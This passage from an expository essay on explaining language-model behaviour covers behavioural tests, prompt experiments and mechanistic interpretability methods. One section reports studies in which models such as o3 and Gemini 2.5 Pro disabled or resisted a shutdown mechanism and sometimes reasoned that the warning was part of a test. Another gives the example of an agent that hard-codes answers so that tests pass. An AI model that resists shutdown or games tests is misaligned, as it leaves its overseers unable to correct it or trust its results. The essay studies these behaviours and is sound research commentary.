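In a simple cipher, only one message fits a given string of code. The first factor on the right should therefore be zero for every other message, and the second factor, how common the message is as text, should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the first factor. If it gives some probability to wrong messages, the second factor will shift the answer towards whichever message reads most like ordinary text. This argument describes the problem the network has to solve, and the network need not compute the two factors separately.

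The cipher in their main example moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a second set, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and for a third they shuffled the words in the second set's sentences, giving "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

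They also compared common and rare versions of the same task. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

| Task | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form a word from a list | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
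| Sort numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

In the first four rows, the first version of each task is far more common on the internet. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a control, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 did about equally well at both, so sorting backwards does not in itself explain the difficulty. Not knowing how words are spelled is also an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 processes tokens, not letters, but in a separate test it spelled 99.9 per cent of a thousand words correctly.

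These errors are evidence about the procedure GPT-4 used, much as timings are for Cummins's multiplying machines. Anyone who decodes by counting back along the alphabet should manage a shift of 2 if they can manage 3, so GPT-4 was probably not using such a procedure reliably. The scores don't show what it was doing instead. It might have stored separate letter-to-letter tables for the common shifts, or had a general procedure too weak to overcome its tendency to produce ordinary sentences.

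The same group later tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it to work through problems at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that the model's accuracy on the cipher still rose from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. Most of the gaps between common and rare tasks had disappeared, but o1-preview's scores were nearly perfect, which can hide a difference in difficulty. So the researchers made the sorting task harder by using only words beginning with *i*, and the model was again much more accurate at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

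OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took, which gave the researchers something like a reaction time. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so the delay before a one-word answer is a poor measure of how hard the question was. The model used far more tokens to form words from second letters than from first letters, although accuracy was almost the same (99.9 and 100 per cent). As with reaction times in mental rotation experiments, the token counts don't show what the extra work was. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for probable text might act while the model writes each step or while it chooses between lines of reasoning, and the counts are consistent with either. Both models are now old, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

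### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's *competence*, their knowledge of a language, from their *performance*, how they use it on a given occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Psychologists make similar allowances for people who misread the instructions or run out of time.

With a language model, the prompt is often the reason for such an allowance. McCoy and colleagues mostly just asked for the answer, although they knew that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy considerably. This was reasonable because they claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, which they could test by prompting the tasks in the same way. To show that GPT-4 could not decode text shifted by two letters, they would have needed it to fail under every sensible prompt.

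Correct answers can also mislead. GPT-4 became much better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt said that the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. It might have had a general method that it used more reliably when temperature was mentioned, or it might have been unable to calculate at all and only remembered many temperature pairs. McCoy and colleagues used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8 per cent of the conversions in a sample of web text, but they could not rule out memory without OpenAI's training data.

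The distinction between competence and performance is easy to abuse, because researchers can attribute any failure to performance. That explanation is credible only if they can identify the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds.

Scientists have been misled before by judging one kind of mind with tests designed for another. The primatologist Frans de Waal recounts that researchers once thought other primates were poor at recognising faces because they had tested them mostly on human faces. The primates turned out to be very good at recognising their own kind. With language models, unsuitable tests can also make them look more capable than they are. If a person decodes one message with a shift of 13, we can reasonably assume they know the method and could use it for other shifts, because hardly anyone has memorised enciphered sentences. We could not assume the same of GPT-4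 when it decoded such a message. A test made from ordinary sentences would also have missed the effect of improbable answers, because it would have contained almost no improbable answers.

People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, and McCoy and colleagues did not test people on their items, so this evidence does not show that people and models differ in kind.

### Tests validated on people

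Psychologists ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). A *construct* is a property, such as mathematical ability, that nobody can measure directly as they would height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic checks. First, tests of the same construct should agree, so a model that does better than average on one mathematics test should also do so on others. Second, tests of the same construct should agree more with one another than with tests of something else.

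A test that passes these checks on people may fail them on models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some correlations were negative, so a model with a better score could behave worse.

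Economic games avoid some of this trouble because the researcher observes choices instead of asking about attitudes. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied *mentalization*, the ability to work out what others believe and intend and to act on it. In one game, the player is an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a program that adapts to the player's choices, decides whether to inspect. Sixty-seven people played the game, and several models each played it about 50 or more times.

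The researchers then fitted rival descriptions of the player to the sequences of choices. In one, the player learns only which choice has paid well. In another, the player predicts the employer's next move from its past moves. In a third, the player also considers how the employer will react to the player's own choices, and this description fitted the human players best. In a fourth, the player does not learn from round to round. As with the human players, the researchers could choose only among the processes they had listed.

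Average earnings were a poor guide to mentalization. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 14.2 points under the ordinary prompt and 22.4 when the prompt required it to predict the employer's move first, but its predictions were significantly less accurate than chance. DeepSeek's model also earned more under the prediction prompt, though its predictions were no better than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prediction prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

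The second game was rock-paper-scissors, which must appear many times in the training text. Models have known biases in the ordinary version, so the researchers renamed the options J, Q and Z. GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of three levels of sophistication and outperformed 184 people. Relabelling makes it less likely that the model was repeating familiar moves, but it could still have used some of what it had learned about the game, because the rules about what beats what stayed the same.

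### Prompts as interventions

Holtzman and Tan separate *prompt engineering*, which looks for whatever wording gets the best results, from *prompt science*, which varies wording to test claims that could turn out false. One such claim is that adding "let's think step by step" makes a model more accurate on mathematics problems. They compare prompt science to learning about an intelligent alien species by playing card games with it, which could reveal things that dissection would miss. They also point out that researchers discovered many of the models' abilities through prompts before anyone knew what to look for inside the models.

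A reworded prompt can fail as an intervention because an extra sentence changes the prompt's length and tone as well as its content. In the temperature experiment, McCoy and colleagues included a control prompt that began with an uninformative sentence describing the task as returning an answer based on an input. GPT-4 did much better with this sentence than without it, and better still when the sentence mentioned temperature. If the researchers had compared only the temperature prompt with the original, they would have attributed the whole improvement to the mention of temperature, when part of it came from adding a sentence.

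Even a well-controlled change of prompt intervenes on the network's input, not its internals. It can show that the answer depends on the mention of temperature, but that dependence is an effect in Cummins's sense and still needs an explanation.

### Why models interfered with being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown. While working through a series of mathematics problems, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. The models had also been told to finish the problems, which a shutdown would prevent, so their behaviour need not reflect the drive for self-preservation that some readers saw in it.

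Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to separate these explanations by rewording the instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of these conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown warning appears | 84% |
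| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown ordered only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure, 93 per cent, includes behaviour other than sabotage. Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if Gemini's next action was to ask for the next problem, so saving its answers or looking through the files counted as non-compliance. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

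The rise from 84 to 100 per cent shows that the behaviour depended on the wording. It counts against a drive strong enough to override a clear order, but the model could still have had a preference for staying on that was too weak to prevent compliance. The last condition is better evidence about such a preference, because it kept the original wording, with no statement of priorities, and removed only the conflict with the unfinished task. A model that valued its own continuation for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs, which puts the true rate of resistance under that prompt below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

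While Google DeepMind was preparing its write-up, Palisade published its own experiments with clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings and found that they worked less well than its own. It concluded that neither set of results was strong evidence of self-preservation, that both were consistent with a mild preference for it, and that this set-up was too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

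A reader commenting on the write-up objected that "ambiguous instructions" was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that a model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task is still preserving itself as a means to an end, and that the same reasoning would apply to almost any task. Another replied that it matters whether the goal comes from the prompt, where a user can change it, or stays with the model across situations. Part of this disagreement comes from using different foils. The wording of the instructions explains why Gemini resisted in one condition rather than another. The unfinished task better explains why it resisted at all, and Google DeepMind's own account includes both.

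The experiment also casts doubt on a claim by Holtzman and Tan that language models do not suffer from observer effects, in which subjects behave differently because they know someone is studying them. In the first condition, 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs contained written reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. The second condition had far fewer non-compliant runs, but 89 per cent of them contained such reasoning. This reasoning may not accurately reflect what caused the behaviour, but it gives researchers grounds to suspect that the model treated the message as part of a game.

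### Recovering a strategy from actions

Google DeepMind learned more from what Gemini did after the warning than it could have from the model's marks in mathematics. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that researchers should routinely study AI agents this way. An *agent* here is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as browsing websites or editing files. In their example, two agents each change a faulty program so that it passes all its tests. One repairs the underlying fault, while the other writes in special answers for the cases that the tests cover. The second program will fail on the next unfamiliar case, even though its test results are identical to the first's.

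They define the problem using an agent's *policy* π, which is roughly a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Let M(π) be the agent's score and φ(π) the property of interest, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify the strategy if two policies exist with

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂)

A behavioural test B examines the agent's actions and has to give different results whenever the strategies differ. For the two programming agents, B might measure how much code each agent changed and how many special cases each added.

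In earlier experiments, Cherep and his collaborators used sequences of actions to distinguish agents that look for the best option from agents that settle for one that is good enough. Many of the agents relied on fragile rules of thumb that did not always show up in their earnings. In another study, they built software that sits between an agent and a shopping website and can change a price or a customer rating while leaving the rest of the page alone. The agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every factor tested. These changes are good interventions on the agent's surroundings, and they show which features its choices depend on.

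Moore's theorem implies that no finite test can distinguish all possible machines, so a researcher can satisfy the definition of B only for a limited range of policies. For example, the two kinds of programming agent are easy to tell apart once someone has thought of both, but a third kind that disguises its special cases as a general repair might pass the test.

Two networks with the same policy can produce the same actions through different internal steps, and behavioural tests cannot distinguish them. Cherep and colleagues accept a division of labour in which behavioural tests reveal a pattern and interpretability researchers then investigate how the network produces it.

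## How interpretability researchers build an explanation from the inside

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find the mechanism behind a network's behaviour by reading and changing its weights and activations. The table compares researchers' access to networks with their access to people and brains.

| | What they can observe | What they can change | Can they repeat a trial exactly? |
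|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | Answers, errors, timing | The task and the instructions | No, because people learn and tire |
| Neuroscientist | Also the activity of brain regions, or of a small share of the cells | Also the activity of groups of cells, mostly in animals | No, for the same reasons |
| Interpretability researcher | Every weight and activation | Any weight or activation, alone or in combination | Yes |

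Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science". Physicists observe the world to find equations that describe it, whereas interpretability researchers already have the equations and have to experiment to understand them. They still have to find the variables that matter. A network might represent a single digit as a pattern across hundreds of activations, none of which means anything alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these variables, usually called *features*, to subatomic particles, because researchers have to propose that they exist and then look for evidence of them.

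### Choosing a behaviour and a contrast

A well-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that was already old and tiny by then. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this the indirect-object task because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in more than 99 per cent of the sentences Wang and colleagues tested.

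The task suits this kind of research because the answer is one word and success is easy to measure. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score called a *logit*. Researchers measure success as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since e³ ≈ 20. Nobody has an equally simple measure for behaviour such as giving tactful advice, which is one reason so many published circuits concern short, artificial tasks.

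The researcher also needs a second sentence for comparison. Changing one word gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end with "John". The two sentences have the same length and grammar, so the network should process them in mostly the same way.

The choice of second sentence determines which foil the explanation addresses. Some part of GPT-2 makes it predict a name after "gave a drink to", but that part presumably works the same way in both sentences, so comparing them won't reveal it. The comparison can only help explain why the model printed "Mary" rather than "John". To explain why it printed a name rather than "the", a researcher would need a different second sentence.

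### Measuring what each part does

GPT-2 is a *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers using two kinds of component. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token. Researchers say a head *attends* to the tokens it gives the most weight. *Neurons* are the ordinary units of a neural network, and they work on one token's list at a time.

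*Activation patching* measures how much a component contributes to the difference between two sentences. It takes three runs, shown here with invented logit differences:

1. Run the model on the original ("clean") sentence and save its activations. The logit difference is 3.5 in favour of "Mary".
2. Run it on the altered ("corrupted") sentence. The difference is −2.5, so the model now favours "John".
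3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but replace one attention head's output with the output saved from the clean run. The difference is now 0.5.

The effect of the patch is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.5 − (−2.5)) / (3.5 − (−2.5)) = 3/6 = 0.5

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Patching this head restored half of it. If patching another head gave −2.2, its score would be 0.3/6 = 0.05, and the researcher would probably ignore it. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

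The scores of different parts don't have to add up to 1. If either of two heads can supply the name on its own, patching either one into the corrupted run gives a score of 1. If the network needs both heads, patching either one alone gives 0, so a researcher who tries them one at a time will miss both. Scores also depend on the direction of the patch. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one reveals heads that the network can't do without, but misses any head that another can replace.

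### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues made their corrupted sentences by putting in three different names, so that no name appeared twice. They then worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected it directly, then for earlier heads that affected those heads, and so on. At each step they patched a head's output only along the route to one later component, leaving its other effects alone, so they could see how the parts were connected as well as which ones mattered.

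They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry that information to the last word of the prompt, where it steers a later group, the *name mover heads*, away from "John". The name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues called these heads "name movers", and they had evidence for the label beyond the patching. The heads attended mainly to the correct name. When they passed a name through one of these heads in isolation, that name was among the top-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

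Surprisingly, the circuit also included heads that made the correct answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues switched off the name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little started copying the name. Psychologists studying brain damage have to assume that no such reorganisation has taken place, but in GPT-2 it happened immediately, without any change to the weights. Someone who relied only on switching parts off would have concluded that the name movers barely mattered.

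The account explains only part of how GPT-2 works out who receives something. It covers sentences built from a small set of templates, and it describes the attention heads but not the neurons, which run as usual.

### Choosing the parts

Attention heads are part of a network's design, so they were an obvious unit to start with. Neurons are also part of the design, but many researchers gave up on them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) traces this to observations that the way a network represents a concept seems to change between layers, that a single fact seems to involve many neurons, and that one neuron often fires on several apparently unrelated inputs. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of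 cars.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons was *superposition*. Anthropic researchers studying the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet assumed that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024). Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can also use more of these directions than it has neurons.

A network could represent three concepts with only two neurons. The two activations give the position of a point on a flat surface, and the network could assign the concepts to three directions 120 degrees apart. Later layers could then read a concept by measuring how far the point lies in its direction. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the errors. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the readings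 are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also produces neurons that respond to more than one concept.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes a list of activations x from the model, converts it into a longer list f and then tries to rebuild x:

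f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry in f is the activation of one feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first part penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* to decompose 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text, DNA sequences and legal language.

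The researcher chooses the length of f and sets λ, which determines how strongly to favour few features over an accurate copy. The features also depend on the training text. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, tried several datasets for *Understanding and steering Llama 3* and found that a collection of chat conversations gave the most useful features for chat. A list of features therefore reflects the researcher's choices as well as the network.

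The copy also leaves things out. In an informal comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing a model's real activations at just one layer with the best copies then available usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Sparse autoencoders have changed since then, but the behaviour under study may still depend on something the copy lost.

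A *transcoder* is a similar network, but it is trained to produce a layer's output from that layer's input, rather than to rebuild its own input as an autoencoder does. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the layer and follow a calculation from one set of features to the next.

Some researchers now think learned features were unnecessary for many purposes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse a set of parts as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

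### Attribution graphs

Finding one circuit in a small model took Wang and colleagues a great deal of work. In 2025 Anthropic published a more automatic method in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how much each contributed to the next.

The method starts by building a *replacement model*, which uses a *cross-layer transcoder* in place of the original model's neurons. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of the prompts.

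Anthropic therefore adjusts the replacement for each prompt. It adds *error* terms that supply whatever the transcoder missed, and it fixes the attention heads' weights on earlier tokens at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee the match.

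With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times a fixed connection strength. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives a total input of 1.0:

| Source | Activation | Connection strength | Contribution |
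|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Feature for naming a capital | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.1 |

A program calculates these contributions throughout the network and removes the parts that have little influence on the answer. Researchers then label the remaining features, often combining several similar ones into a single box. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model did not rely entirely on the step through Texas.

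The error terms can be measured but not interpreted, so a graph in which they contribute heavily explains little. Fixing the attention weights leaves a larger gap, because a graph can then show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head moved it there. For the indirect-object task, this would omit the central step, in which earlier heads direct the name movers' attention away from "John". Each graph also covers only one prompt, and it normally leaves out inactive features, even if their inactivity affected the answer. Anthropic said its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

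One way to judge the method is to try it on a mechanism researchers already know a good deal about. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and used the greater-than task, in which the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. Earlier researchers had mapped a circuit for this task, so Goodfire could compare its features with that circuit.

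### Giving the parts names

Training gives each feature a number but no name. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it was most active and look for what they have in common. Language models now do much of this work, and their labels can differ even for a simple feature. In Neuronpedia, a public database of features, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled one GPT-2 feature "words related to cleaning or clearing", while GPT-4o mini labelled it as instances of the word "clean" or its variations. Only the first label implies that the feature should respond to "clear the table".

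A label based on inputs can also miss what a part does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely in answer to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it contributes the same thing to the output in these two cases.

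*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards that researchers use for saying that a unit has a single meaning:

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description covers its behaviour;
- it plays a single causal role;
- nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet one standard and fail another, as the John neuron does, so any count of neurons with one meaning depends on which standard researchers use.

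### Do most neurons have one main meaning?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a *pole*. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

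Cammarata helped find the cat-and-car neuron that made polysemanticity famous, and he now says it detects V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because, of the two descriptions, only "V shape" predicts them.

Cammarata thinks that most neurons that look polysemantic came to respond to more inputs by generalising. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In his account, the meanings share a neuron because they are related, whereas superposition would put unrelated meanings together. It is less clear that such a neuron has one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind,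 considers Cammarata's definition too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic.

The Hindustan Times also gives figures for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of them. He now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling is only about four percentage points either way.

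The larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. The old figure came from a stricter test. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and the description captured more than half the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test because of its weaker activations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, therefore warns against treating 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent as results on the same scale. Cammarata says that his percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with what someone views as "one thing".

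His colleagues tested how much the weak activations matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called *experts*. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of those neurons' activations to zero, prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They found that most neurons had one role or one dominant role, although they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons add to the output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

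These results make the neuron a much more promising unit than it seemed in 2023. Nanda's main objection, as the Hindustan Times reports it, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks.

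The objection is sound, although the example is deliberately silly. A small rise in average prediction error is weak evidence about rare behaviour, because something a model does once in a million conversations hardly affects the average. Researchers can also label two neurons accurately without knowing what the network does when both are active. Cammarata would reply that explanations constrain one another, so each neuron becomes easier to understand as researchers map more of its neighbours. This is a plausible reason to expect progress, but researchers would still need a way to know when the map is complete.

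Larger models are harder to explain completely. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the little-known group inneratom-ai tested 23 open models, keeping only as many neurons in each as were needed to limit the rise in error to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if all those neurons had clear labels, a researcher would still have to work out which of them explained a particular answer. The group plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure directly.

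## How explanations from the inside are tested and where the tests fall short

A circuit with labelled parts is a hypothesis about how a network produces its answers. Researchers test it by removing parts of the network or changing its internal values, then comparing the result with what the hypothesis predicts.

### Running a circuit by itself

An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* to the extent that it reproduces the network's outputs. Researchers test a circuit for this by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the outputs stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested their indirect-object circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit alone preserved 87 per cent of it.

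A circuit can pass this test and still leave out something important. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can supply the name "Mary" by itself. A circuit containing only A gives the right answers, but anyone relying on it would expect the network to fail without A, when in fact B would supply the name. Wang and colleagues therefore used three criteria. Here F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, F(C) is the circuit's, and ∖K means "with the heads in set K removed":

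- *faithfulness*: F(C) is close to F(M);
- *completeness*: F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every set K of heads in the circuit;
- *minimality*: for every head in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head as well as K changes the result a lot.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 when at least one of heads A and B works and 0 when neither does. The circuit {A} fails completeness, because removing A lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0 but leaves the model's at 3.5. The circuit {A, B} passes, but removing A alone from it changes nothing, so the researcher has to be able to remove B first when testing minimality. If removing a head makes no difference regardless of which other heads are missing, it fails minimality and doesn't belong in the circuit.

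Completeness is hard to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested random ones and also searched for subsets whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model most differently. The search found large differences, which they took as a sign that their account was incomplete. The scores also depend on what replaces the removed parts. Setting a head's output to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs with real text, in which case its errors are poor evidence of what the head normally does.

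### Parts that take over

Some heads in GPT-2 take over when others stop working, and other models compensate in similar ways. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a much larger language model and found that later layers often compensated for part of the loss. One possible cause is *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favours networks with backup components. But they also found compensation in models trained without dropout.

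Because later parts of a network can compensate when a head is removed, the head can have two quite different effects. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5. If a researcher removes it and holds every later part at its original value, the difference falls to 1.5. If the later parts can change, it might fall only to 3.1, because they add 1.6. The first measurement shows what the head contributed on this run, and the second shows how much the network depends on it. A researcher can make both measurements, but a large model has far too many combinations of parts to test them all.

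### Lessons from a microprocessor

Removing parts can also mislead when no other part compensates for the loss. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip in early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, and the simulation gave the state of every transistor at every moment. The study treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

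They removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing a transistor made no difference in a little under half of the cases, and stopped all three games in about as many. The remaining transistors affected some games but not others, and some seemed essential to only one. These perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter in that game and not the others. Someone who found brain areas like these might instead conclude that one was for Donkey Kong and another for Space Invaders, as psychologists infer separate components from a double dissociation. Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative. In some, it varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although brightness had nothing to do with their function.

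There are two reasons not to be too pessimistic about this result. First, the games are programs held in memory, so nobody could have explained the differences between them from the transistors alone. Second, Jonas and Kording deliberately used the methods without a hypothesis about what the chip computes. An engineer who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could feed it pairs of numbers and check the sums.

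*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar lesson from research on speech. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits people need to process speech, but they understood what each part did much better once they had hypotheses about the steps of the computation. Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability researchers stop once they have located a part of the network that affects the output. The paper cites work on GPT models in which researchers located layers that carried factual information but found that changing those layers did not reliably change the fact the model recalled.

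### Comparing steps as well as outputs

Cummins's two multiplying machines give the same answers, so a description of the school method is behaviourally faithful to the machine that adds repeatedly, but it is the wrong explanation of that machine. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that such an explanation lacks *explanatory faithfulness*. Under their definition, an explanation is more faithful the more closely its intermediate values for each layer match the activations that the network computes there, over some set of inputs. It should be possible to run the explanation like a program and to locate each of its steps in the network.

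An explanation might contain a single value, such as "running total = 5", where the network has a list of several hundred numbers. To compare them, a researcher needs a rule for translating between the two and a way to check that the network uses the translated value.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *causal abstraction* for neural networks. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that matching interventions on the two have matching results.

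Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The researcher can test this with an *interchange intervention*, which swaps a value between two inputs:

1. Run the network on a base input, (2, 3, 4). It outputs 9, and S should be 5.
2. Run it on a source input, (6, 1, 9). It outputs 16, and S should be 7. Save the activations that supposedly hold S.
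3. Run the base input again, but with the saved activations in place of the original ones. If they hold S, the network should now compute 7 + 4 = 11.

An answer of 11 matches neither of the original outputs, and other hypotheses about the same activations predict different answers:

| What the swapped activations hold | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| a only | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
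| b + c | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| The final total | 16 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 9 |

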